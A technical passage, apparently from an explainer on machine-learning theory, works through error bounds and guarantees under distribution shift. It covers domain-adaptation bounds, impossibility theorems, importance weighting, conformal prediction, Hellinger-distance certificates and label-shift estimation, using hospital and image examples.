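Adding yellow-pixel photos without their answers to the training data does not lower the bound, because the photos are the same in both worlds. Lowering it requires obtaining correct answers for some of these photos or assuming that the second world is not the real one.

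### Grue and the choice of language

The argument goes back at least to David Hume, who asked what grounds anyone has for expecting the Sun to rise tomorrow, given only that it always has. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented colour word. In Aaronson and colleagues' wording, *grue* means "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter", and *bleen* means the reverse. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green".

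Most people reply that the grue hypothesis is needlessly complicated because it includes an arbitrary date. Goodman answered that this depends on the vocabulary. Speakers whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so to them the green hypothesis would be the complicated one with the arbitrary date.

The same reversal is possible for the photos. Let $c$ mean "shows a cat", $p$ mean "has a yellow pixel" and $z$ mean $c$ XOR $p$. In a language whose basic terms are $c$ and $p$, the two rules are "$c$" and "$c$ XOR $p$", so the cat rule is shorter. If the basic terms are $z$ and $p$ instead, the same rules become "$z$ XOR $p$" and "$z$", so the cat rule is longer.

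A preference for simplicity determines which rule to choose only after someone has fixed a language for describing the rules. With enough data, the choice of language hardly affects the previous section's bounds on short descriptions, because switching languages lengthens a description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation manual. An extra 100 bits widens the margin by at most 5.9 percentage points with 10,000 examples, and by at most 0.06 points with 100 million. But in the pixel example, more red-pixel photos never make the choice of language matter less, because both rules fit all of them perfectly.

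Aaronson and colleagues propose taking the features of the world as given, such as what one sees and hears, and preferring rules that depend on few of them. "Green" then depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on the stone and the date. (The overlap assumption mentioned in the first section belongs to their theorem about such sparse rules.) This is sensible, but it relies on a claim about which features are basic, and Goodman's imaginary speakers would dispute that claim. For a neural network, the architecture and training procedure play the role of the language, and theorists have no settled account of which functions they tend to produce.

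### A bound with a term for the shift

If a bound needs an assumption about how the two distributions are related, the next step is to write that assumption into the bound. This is the aim of the theory of *domain adaptation*, in which a learner has correct answers from one distribution and has to predict well on another. A typical case is a spam filter that learned from one group of users' email and now has to serve a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. For every function $h$ in a hypothesis class $H$,

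$$R_{\text{dep}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{train}}(h) \;+\; \tfrac12 d \;+\; \lambda.$$

Here $R_{\text{dep}}$ is the error rate on the deployment distribution, and $R_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on the training distribution, which a held-out test can estimate.

The *divergence* $d$ measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the functions in $H$. Take any two functions in the class and find how often they disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two frequencies that any pair can produce:

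$$\tfrac12 d = \max_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{\text{train}}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{\text{dep}}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest *joint error* of any function in $H$, where a function's joint error is its error rate on the training distribution plus its error rate on the deployment distribution. The function that achieves this minimum is $h^*$.

The proof takes three steps.

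1. On the deployment distribution, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So $R_{\text{dep}}(h)$ is at most $R_{\text{dep}}(h^*)$ plus the frequency of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of $d$, that frequency is at most the frequency of disagreement on the training distribution plus $\tfrac12 d$.
3. Where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a training case, at least one of them is wrong. So their frequency of disagreement there is at most $R_{\text{train}}(h) + R_{\text{train}}(h^*)$.

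Adding these up gives the bound. The second step needs only the gap for pairs that include the deployed model, and later bounds based on *disagreement discrepancy* are smaller because they use this fact.

We can work through an example by hand using the two hospitals from the first section, where 70 and 30 percent of patients are under 65. Suppose that at both hospitals 2 percent of the younger patients and 12 percent of the older ones have sepsis, and that $H$ contains only the four rules based only on age group: predict sepsis for nobody, for the young, for the old, or for everyone. The best rule at either hospital is to predict sepsis for nobody, which would be useless in a clinic but makes the errors easy to follow.

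| Quantity | Value | Does it require outcomes from the new hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the home hospital | 5% | no |
| Half the divergence (70% against 30% under 65) | 40% | no |
| Joint error of the best rule (5% + 9%) | 14% | yes |
| Bound on error at the new hospital | 59% | yes |
| Actual error at the new hospital | 9% | yes |

The bound is valid but more than six times the true figure. Most of the excess comes from the divergence, which counts the whole change in age mix as if the model might be wrong about every additional older patient.

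### Which terms anyone can estimate

Estimating the divergence requires only inputs. A simple procedure is to mix records from both hospitals and look for the rule that best guesses which hospital each record came from. If that rule is wrong about a fraction $a$ of the home records and a fraction $b$ of the new ones, half the divergence between the two samples is $1 - a - b$. In the example, the best rule guesses "new hospital" for anyone over 65. It is wrong about 30 percent of each group, so half the divergence is again 40 percent.

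This procedure was the main advance in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' paper. An older, stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of all sets of inputs, can't be estimated reliably from finite samples. Three difficulties remain in practice. For most useful classes, finding the best rule is computationally intractable, and any worse rule gives an estimate that is too low, so the result is no longer a proven bound. The theorem also adds a margin for sampling error. For scores that weight ten measurements, the published formula (with generous constants) gives a margin of about 60 percentage points with 10,000 records from each hospital and 7 points with a million. Finally, networks that can fit random labels, like the ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, can separate any two samples perfectly, so half the estimated divergence would be 100 percent even if both samples came from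 the same hospital.

The joint error is a more serious obstacle, because it includes an error rate on the deployment distribution. A hospital with enough outcomes to estimate that rate could test the model on those patients instead. Without outcomes, someone has to argue from knowledge of the subject that a single rule works in both places. This is plausible for spam, since users largely agree about which messages are spam, but it may be false for two hospitals with different monitoring equipment. A richer class $H$ is more likely to contain such a rule but also contains more pairs of functions that can disagree, so $\lambda$ falls while $d$ rises.

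Later theorists have changed the measure of divergence many times without removing this problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 families of bounds and marks 16 as containing a term that nobody can estimate. Some of the other eight rely on a strong assumption instead, such as that the deployment distribution is a mixture of the training distributions.

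### What one pixel does to the bound

Suppose $H$ contains both "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel". The two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every deployment photo, so half the divergence is 100 percent. The rule "cat" is right on both distributions, so the joint error is zero. The bound for a network that has learned "cat" perfectly is therefore $0 + 100 + 0 = 100$ percent, but the network's actual error is zero.

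A tighter proof would not fix this, because the bound has to hold for every function in the class, including "cat XOR yellow pixel", which makes no errors in training and is wrong about every deployment photo. A single irrelevant detail can push the divergence to its maximum. If the new hospital's scanner prints a different maker's mark in the corner of each image, half the divergence between the two hospitals may be 100 percent even though the anatomy looks the same. Aaronson and colleagues write that the condition for a useful bound of this kind is virtually never met in the cases people care about.

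A model can still fail after the shift if we delete the pixel, or more generally transform the inputs until the two distributions look alike, and then train on the result. Many methods do this with neural networks. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the transformed inputs match and the training error is small, yet the model fails after the shift. This can happen even with only one number per patient. Suppose the home hospital's values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, the new hospital's between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" for every value between −0.5 and 1.5.

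Suppose we now add 1 to every home value and subtract 1 from every new value, so that both hospitals have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The divergence $d$ is now zero. But the correct answer is "yes" for values above 0.5 at home and for values below 0.5 at the new hospital, so the rule "yes above 0.5" makes no mistakes in training and gets every case wrong in deployment. One rule worked at both hospitals before the transformation, but no rule does now. The transformation has eliminated $d$, which the hospital can measure, but increased $\lambda$, which it can't.

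*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly criticizes the usual theory for ignoring the information such a transformation destroys. It also argues that requiring the two distributions to match is often far too strict, and proposes a bound based on how much of the deployment distribution the training data cover.

### What covariate shift adds

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do without the divergence or the joint error under assumptions that many practitioners regard as sufficient. The learner has labelled examples from the training distribution but only unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution, like the new hospital before its outcomes arrive. The paper considers three assumptions: the divergence is small, the joint error is small, and the shift is a covariate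 shift, meaning that each input has the same correct answer in both distributions.

By the bound above, a small divergence and a small joint error are together enough for a guarantee. Covariate shift with only one of the two is not enough. In either case, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a way of assigning the correct answers that satisfies both assumptions but makes the learner err on at least half of the deployment inputs with probability at least one half.

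The construction for a small divergence is easy to follow with a blood measurement that takes whole values from 0 to 199.

1. The home hospital's patients have odd values, spread evenly, and none of them has sepsis. The new hospital's patients have even values, also spread evenly.
2. The class $H$ contains threshold rules, which predict sepsis for every value below some cut-off. Two such rules disagree on a run of consecutive values. Any run contains almost as many odd values as even ones, so half the divergence is only 1 percent.
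3. No value occurs at both hospitals, so no value can have different answers at the two. Covariate shift holds automatically.
4. In one possible world, every patient at the new hospital has sepsis. In another, none does. The learner receives exactly the same data in both, so its two error rates add up to 100 percent.

In the world without sepsis, the rule "nobody has sepsis" is right everywhere, so the joint error is zero and the bound for that rule is 1 percent. In the world where every new patient has sepsis, the best threshold rule has a joint error of 99 percent, and the bound for "nobody has sepsis" is 100 percent. Both bounds are correct, but the new hospital cannot tell which one applies to it.

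Real measurements don't alternate like this, but the example matters for real data because of its third step. In records with hundreds of measurements, hardly any two patients are identical. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when no input appears in both samples, any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift. The assumption that identical inputs have identical answers then has no consequences that anyone could check. It starts to have some only if someone adds that *similar* inputs have similar answers, and specifies what counts as similar. (Giving every value a tiny probability at both hospitals, so that the two technically overlap, does not rescue the learner, because a finite sample will almost never contain the rare values.)

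When the joint error must be small, the construction places all the deployment inputs in a range that contains only 1 percent of the training inputs, so a rule's answers in that range barely affect its training error. Some rule therefore has a joint error of at most 2 percent whether the deployment answers are all "yes" or all "no", and again the learner can't tell which they are.

The same paper shows how correcting for covariate shift by reweighting the training cases can go wrong. Suppose the home patients are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, and all have sepsis except those between 97 and 99. All the new patients are between 99 and 100. The best threshold rule for the home data predicts sepsis below 97, so it predicts no sepsis for any new patient. If the new patients follow the home pattern, this rule is wrong about all of them, and reweighting reduces the error to zero. If the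 relation has reversed in that range, the original rule is right about all of them, and reweighting raises the error to 100 percent. The available data are identical in the two cases. In Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, the misapplied correction failed to help but did no harm.

Stronger assumptions reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that the two distributions are very closely related and that a small class of rules contains one that is perfect for the deployment distribution. Even then, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they found settings in which most of those examples can be inputs without answers, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

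### Whether real shifts are worst cases

One can fairly object that the worlds in these proofs are contrived. A learner that must do badly in one of two worlds may do perfectly well in the actual one. None of the theorems implies that a real cat detector will fail when a pixel turns yellow, and Aaronson and colleagues chose that example because nobody seriously expects it to. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves write that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines.

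The objection is right about what to expect, but it does not provide a guarantee. Someone who dismisses the world where yellow pixels reverse the answer is relying on knowledge of cats and cameras that did not come from the training photos. Such knowledge is overwhelming for cats but weaker for sepsis. A hospital that had assumed "the relation between readings and sepsis won't change" would have been wrong when the Sepsis-3 criteria were introduced. Sometimes people also choose the shift to cause errors. Spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through, so for a spam filter it is reasonable to plan for something close to the worst case.

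The theorems do not rule out every guarantee. They apply only to a learner with no correct answers from the deployment distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that has a few such answers and minimises a weighted average of its two error rates, with weight $\alpha$ on deployment cases and $1-\alpha$ on training cases. This average differs from the true deployment error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d + \lambda)$. In the hospital example $\tfrac12 d + \lambda$ is 54 percent, so the gap is at most 27 points with equal weights and 5.4 points with $\alpha = 0.9$. However, a larger $\alpha$ makes the learner depend more on the small deployment sample.

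A second option is to restrict the shift. One might assume, for example, that no input becomes more than ten times as frequent in deployment as in training. This caps the density ratio and leads to a bound on the error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether such an assumption holds, and that it should be mathematically precise and strong enough to prove something. In 2010 they had the impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements. Covariate shift is precise, but their theorems show that it is too weak.

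Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead treat each hospital as one draw from a population of hospitals, as the bound for the supplier's ten successes did. They assume only that some rule in the class has a tolerable error rate, say 30 percent, at every hospital in the population. Their learner collects data from several randomly chosen hospitals and picks the rule whose worst error rate among them is lowest. With enough sampled hospitals, the chosen rule's error rate will probably be below a limit slightly above 30 percent at all but a small fraction of new hospitals.

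This guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average error across hospitals, because an average of 25 percent could mean no errors at three quarters of the hospitals and every prediction wrong at the rest. The number of hospitals required is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the class, which is manageable for a points score but far too high for a large network. It can be much smaller if the hospitals resemble one another. In the photo example, a single training source with yellow pixels would be enough to eliminate "cat XOR yellow pixel". The guarantee still relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but applies it to hospitals instead of patients.

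Experiments on trained models can also reveal regularities that no theorem predicts. Suppose an engineer trains 1,000 networks on photos with a red pixel, turns the pixel yellow, and finds that the change makes none of them confuse cats with dogs. By the rule of three, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of networks trained this way would do so. This is a guarantee about this training method and this change. To extend it to a watermark, a new camera or a snowy background, she has to assume that networks respond to those changes as they do to a yellow pixel, and her experiment provides no evidence for that.

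## Error bounds for shifts of a stated kind

The engineer's test of 1,000 networks covers one change to one pixel. A theorem can cover many changes at once if it specifies which shifts are possible. Several restrictions on the possible shifts lead to an error bound for any black-box model. These restrictions differ in how much they require us to know about the deployment distribution, and in whether data could show that they hold.

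### When no input becomes much more common

The *density ratio* $w(x)$ is the number of times more frequent an input $x$ is in deployment than in training. Under covariate shift, the model is equally likely to be wrong about a given input in both places. Let $e(x)$ be that probability and $W$ the largest ratio. Then

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,e(x)\big] \;\le\; W \cdot R_{\text{train}}.$$

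If no input becomes more than 20 times as frequent in deployment as in training, a model that errs on 1 percent of training inputs errs on at most 20 percent of deployment inputs. The error reaches 20 percent when the model is wrong on every input in a group that grows from 1 percent of inputs to 20 percent. If inputs can become 100 times as frequent, the bound for this model is 100 percent, which rules nothing out.

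Patients over 65 make up 30 percent of admissions at the home hospital and 70 percent at the new one, a ratio of 2.33. The ratio for younger patients is 0.43. The model's error is 5 percent at the home hospital, so it can be at most 2.33 times that, or 11.7 percent, at the new one. The actual error there is 9 percent. The divergence bound in the previous section gave 59 percent for the same error rates. The density-ratio bound is tighter because it assumes that the model's error rate within each age group stays the same.

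An input that never occurs in training has an infinite ratio, but an extra term can keep the bound finite. For any cap $W$, the deployment error is at most $W$ times the training error plus the share of deployment inputs whose ratio exceeds $W$. Suppose a tenth of the new hospital's patients are children, whom the home hospital never treats, and the adults at both hospitals follow the same distribution. Every adult then has a ratio of 0.9, so with $W = 0.9$ the error at the new hospital is at most $0.9 \times 5 + 10 = 14.5$ percent.

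Ratios are hard to cap when a record holds many measurements, because small changes in each one multiply. If ten independent yes-or-no measurements each go from 50 percent "yes" at the home hospital to 60 percent at the new one, a patient with ten "yes" readings is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as frequent at the new hospital. With 100 such measurements, the largest ratio is about 83 million.

Samples of inputs can justify a cap for a few broad groups, such as age bands. For detailed records, a cap requires a further assumption about how the data behave. The covariate shift assumption is still just as hard to check.

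### Reweighting the home hospital's records

The same equation also gives an estimate of the deployment error. *Importance weighting* multiplies each mistake in the home hospital's test set by that patient's ratio before averaging. Mistakes on older patients count 2.33 times and mistakes on younger ones 0.43 times. The average comes to about 9 percent, which is the correct deployment error, and the calculation uses no outcomes from the new hospital.

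The estimate is less certain than an ordinary test result, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate it. A common measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe as a popular heuristic. In the age example, 10,000 home records are worth about 5,700. If the new hospital were a clinic for people over 90, who make up 1 percent of the home patients, only 100 records would have any weight, and the margin of error would be 13.6 percentage points instead of 1.4. With the ten measurements that each shifted from 50 to 60 percent, 10,000 records are worth about 6,800. With a hundred such measurements they are worth about 200.

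Importance weighting fails without warning where the two distributions don't overlap. The home records include no children, so the weighted average describes only the adults, and its margin of error is the same as if the children didn't exist.

The weights usually have to be estimated from data. Tibshirani and colleagues mix inputs from both places and train a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat p(x)$ that a record came from the new place. The weight is then $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, which is proportional to the density ratio if the classifier's probabilities are right. One of their classifiers, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gave a probability of exactly 1 for about 2 percent of cases. This makes the weight infinite, so they restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

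This was harmless in their experiment because they had constructed the shift and knew that the distributions overlapped. At a real hospital, a probability of 1 might mean that the home hospital has never seen a similar patient, and the restriction would hide that. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that no theory shows weights from a fitted logistic regression to be correct. They add that an analyst may prefer a biased unweighted analysis to an unbiased weighted one with very high variance.

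The problem is much easier if the two populations differ through one simple variable. In an example from Tibshirani and colleagues, one hospital asks another for predictions about its patients. The first hospital reports how common a sensitive yes-or-no characteristic is among them, but not which patients have it. If patients with the characteristic have the same distribution of other measurements at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the weights depend only on how common the characteristic is at each hospital. Hospitals that can pool their inputs can test part of this assumption, for example by comparing the blood values of women over 65 at the two hospitals.

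### Intervals from ranked errors

Many users need a range for a single prediction more than an overall error rate. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, puts such a range around the output of any model. Suppose the home hospital has a black-box model that predicts how many days a patient will stay, and it wants the range to contain the true answer in 90 percent of cases. This share is called *coverage*. One version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

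1. Fix the model, and collect 99 past patients whom the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each of them, compute a score, the absolute difference between the actual and the predicted length of stay.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.5 days.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 2.5 days.

The proof is by counting. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true length of stay. Ties can only raise the coverage. With $n$ calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate of $\alpha$, the interval uses the score with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. For 90 percent coverage, this requires at least nine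 calibration cases.

The argument requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Coverage does not depend on the quality of the model, because a poor model has large scores, which make the intervals wide. If the model predicts a diagnosis instead of a number, the score can be one minus the model's confidence in a label, and the method returns a set of possible labels.

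The 90 percent is an average over patients and over the sets of 99 that the hospital might have collected. For a given set, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about three points. Because coverage is also averaged over patients, the intervals may miss every patient over 85 if such patients make up a tenth of admissions.

According to Tibshirani and colleagues, Vovk and later Lei and Wasserman proved that if a method guarantees 90 percent coverage at each separate value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length. A hospital can still guarantee coverage for a group that it names in advance, such as patients over 85, by calibrating on that group alone. It needs a separate set of calibration cases for each group.

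### What happens to coverage after a shift

Weighting the calibration scores can restore coverage under covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each score by its patient's density ratio and assign the new patient's weight to an added score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 percent of the total. If the ratios are correct, coverage is at least 90 percent on the deployment distribution.

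The imaginary score matters for unusual patients. Suppose the weights of the 99 calibration cases add up to 99. A new patient with a ratio above 11 then has more than a tenth of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible length of stay. This interval is useless as a prediction, but it is never wrong, and it alerts the doctor that the patient is unusual.

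Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing sections). They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create the shift, they resampled the test cases to make certain values of two of the five inputs more common. The average coverage over 5,000 random splits, with a target of 90 percent, was as follows:

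| Test cases | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true density ratios | 90.8% |
| Shifted | ratios estimated from inputs | 91.0% |

The last row is encouraging because it uses no outcomes from the shifted distribution. But the shifted test set was resampled from the original data, so the covariate shift assumption held by construction, and there were only five inputs. The experiment shows that the correction works when this assumption is true, but not how often it is true in practice.

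The theorem also requires that the deployment distribution not depend on the training data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) emphasises. This condition fails when a laboratory trains a model on past experiments and then uses it to choose the next ones. Other researchers call this situation feedback covariate shift and have derived a weighted method for it.

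Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much coverage is lost when nobody knows the ratios. The user chooses fixed weights in advance, typically higher ones for recent cases. Write $\tilde w_i$ for the share of the total weight on calibration case $i$, where the total includes a weight of 1 for the new case. They prove that

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_i .$$

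Here $d_i$ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of the list of scores before and after swapping the new case with case $i$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

The bound holds for any shift, including a change in the relation between inputs and answers, but it may be too loose to guarantee anything. Suppose each case has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, and the distribution changed abruptly $k$ cases ago. The loss of coverage is then at most $0.99^k$, which is 100 percentage points at the moment of the change, about 37 after 100 cases and about 5 after 300.

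Because the distances are between scores rather than raw inputs, changes to the inputs that don't affect the scores don't reduce coverage. A network that has learned "cat" perfectly gives the same scores for photos with red pixels and photos with yellow pixels, so its loss of coverage is zero, whereas the divergence bound for it was 100 percent. Calculating a score requires the correct answer, so nobody can measure these distances without outcomes from deployment. Barber and colleagues recommend the method to people who know roughly how their data drift.

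Barber and colleagues also tested the method on naturally occurring shifts. One data set records electricity prices, demand and transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years in the 1990s. Ordinary conformal intervals for the transfers, with a target of 90 percent, covered the true value 85.2 percent of the time. They fell short mostly in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier. Weighting recent cases more heavily raised coverage to 89.0 percent. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the records into random order, the ordinary method reached 89.9 percent, so the drift over time caused the shortfall. In this experiment the method received the true answer after every prediction, which isn't possible in a hospital that waits weeks for outcomes.

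A second test used the 2020 US presidential election. Barber and colleagues calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. Ordinary conformal intervals around a linear regression covered 74 percent of those counties instead of 90.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound on the loss of coverage by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance suits the problem because coverage depends only on whether a score falls below a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the older bound allows a loss of 200 percentage points, while the new one supports an interval with 90 percent coverage in large samples. The new bound still requires a value for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which, like the total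 variation it replaces, concerns scores that include the correct answers.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. A developer could collect 99 questions with known answers, score the correct answer to each by the model's confidence in it, and set a threshold so that the set of retained answers contains the correct one 90 percent of the time. This guarantee covers new questions from the same source. Users' questions after release have a different distribution, and since hardly any question occurs in both collections, the developer can't estimate a density ratio for whole texts. The developer could instead weight by something coarser, such as topic, but would then have to assume that scores within each topic have the same distribution before and after release. Checking that assumption requires graded answers to real users' questions.

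### Every distribution within a given distance

A *distributionally robust* bound covers all shifts up to a certain size, whatever their kind. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, prove one for any model, provided that its loss has an upper limit. They measure size by *Hellinger distance*, which for distributions with probabilities $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ over cases $z$ (an input together with its correct answer) satisfies

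$$H^2 = 1 - \sum_z \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case.

Weber and colleagues prove their theorem by treating distributions as vectors of length one. For error rates, a shorter argument gives the same result.

1. Divide all cases into those that the model gets right and those that it gets wrong. The second group has probability $\varepsilon$ in training and $\varepsilon'$ in deployment.
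2. Merging cases into two groups can only make two distributions look more alike. So if the distance between the full distributions is at most $\rho$, then $\sqrt{\varepsilon\varepsilon'} + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon')} \ge 1-\rho^2$.
3. The largest $\varepsilon'$ that satisfies this inequality is

$$\varepsilon'_{\max} = \sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\big),$$

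as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. Beyond that point the bound is 100 percent.

| Hellinger distance | Certified error if training error is 1% | Certified error if training error is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 66.0% |

These values leave out the sampling error in the measured training error. No formula using only this information can give a tighter bound, because for each entry some distribution at that distance produces exactly that error rate.

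The age shift between the two hospitals has a distance of 0.29, which gives a certified error of 35 percent, compared with 11.7 percent from the largest density ratio. The certificate is looser, but it covers changes in what a reading means, provided that the total distance stays below 0.29. It also holds when overlap is missing. For example, if a tenth of a new hospital's patients are children and its adults resemble the home patients, the distance is 0.23 and the certified error is 27 percent. The direct argument gave 14.5 percent, but it required knowing exactly what had changed.

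Earlier certificates of this kind mostly measured the shift by Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. They also required a limit on how sharply the model's loss can change between nearby inputs, and such limits are loose or impossible to compute for large networks. The certificate of Weber and colleagues needs only the average and variance of the loss on a sample, so it works for full-sized image classifiers and language models such as BERT. Weber and colleagues report the first non-vacuous bounds of this type on ImageNet, at 99 percent confidence, as well as certificates for CIFAR-10 photographs, Yelp reviews and SNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences.

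They generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp to see how loose the certificates are. The certificates were valid, but the certified and observed errors were clearly apart. Part of this gap exists because a certificate at a given distance has to cover many kinds of shift besides changes in the class mix, and random changes rarely hit the worst one.

The bound was much closer to the actual error in an experiment with coloured digits. In the training data the digits 0–4 were green and 5–9 were red, and in the test data the colours were reversed. A classifier learned to use colour, so it was perfect on the training data and failed on the reversed digits. Weber and colleagues then mixed the two sets. If a fifth of the digits have reversed colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.32, and the formula gives a certified error of at most 20 percent for a classifier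 with no training errors. A classifier that uses only colour has exactly this error, because it gets every reversed digit wrong.

Someone still has to supply the radius $\rho$. If only the class mix changes, it can be calculated from the old and new class frequencies. Under covariate shift, one could in principle estimate it from unlabelled inputs, but Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem for realistic data. Small changes in many measurements can also produce a large distance. If each measurement goes from 50 to 60 percent "yes", the distance is 0.22 with ten measurements and 0.63 with a hundred. At 0.63, the certified error for a model with 5 percent training error is 83 percent.

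It is easier to show from data that a shift exceeds a given radius than that it stays within it. Merging cases can only shrink the distance between two distributions, so comparing a simple summary of them gives a lower limit on that distance. The age groups alone show that the two hospitals are at least 0.29 apart, ignoring sampling error, so a certificate for a radius of 0.2 does not apply to this move. No such comparison gives an upper limit, because the hospitals may differ in something the summary leaves out. A regulator who asks for "certified robustness at radius 0.2" for a model with a 5 percent training error learns that the error is at most 24 percent if the new distribution is within 0.2 of the old one, but not whether a particular hospital meets that condition.

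### When only the frequency of each answer changes

Label shift is the most favourable case because unlabelled inputs can show how large the change is. Lipton and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, and for months after the model is released in August, it flags about 0.1 percent of images. In January it flags 5 percent. They ask what the true rate of pneumonia is now and whether the model is still accurate.

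Suppose the August tests showed that the model flags 60 percent of patients with pneumonia and 0.04 percent of the others. Under label shift, pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in January as in August, so these two rates have not changed. If $q$ is the new rate of pneumonia, then

$$0.05 = 0.60\,q + 0.0004\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 8.3$ percent. The model now misses 40 percent of a much larger group, so its error rate has risen about fortyfold, from 0.08 to 3.3 percent. The calculation uses no diagnosis from January.

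With $k$ possible answers there are $k$ equations of this kind, and their coefficients form the model's *confusion matrix*, which records how often it gives each answer for each true label. Solving the equations yields the ratio of new to old frequency for every label. Developers can use these ratios to reweight the training examples and retrain the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to use them as weights in conformal prediction. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of Lipton and colleagues' estimator for screening tests in 1966.

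The method makes three assumptions. The shift must be a label shift. Every label that occurs in deployment must also occur in training, which fails if a new disease appears. The confusion matrix must be invertible, so that the equations have a single solution. In the pneumonia example, this only requires the model to flag sick and healthy patients at different rates, which can be checked with the August data. The model doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated.

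An inaccurate model does make the estimate less precise. The margin of error for $q$ is the margin for the share of images flagged, divided by the difference between the flagging rates for the sick and the healthy. With 10,000 January X-rays, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points for the flagged share and 2.3 points for $q$. If the model flagged 60 percent of the sick and 50 percent of the healthy, the margin for $q$ would be 14 points.

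Rare labels make the estimate less precise. A test set of 10,000 X-rays from August contains only about ten cases of pneumonia. If the model flagged six of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 26 to 88 percent, and the estimate for January could range from 5.6 to 19 percent. Lipton and colleagues advise developers to collect equal numbers of examples for every label if they can choose which examples to label.

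The label shift in the experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 was created by resampling, so that assumption was again true by construction. Under that assumption, the method worked well on images. A rival technique that compares whole images could not handle more than about 8,000 examples.

Unlabelled inputs can refute an assumption of label shift, but not one of covariate shift. Under label shift, the January X-rays are a mixture of the same two kinds of image as the August ones, in new proportions. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the August images by the estimated ratios and testing whether the result matches the January images. A clear mismatch refutes the assumption, but a match doesn't prove it, because the January labels are unknown and other ways of assigning them fit the same images.

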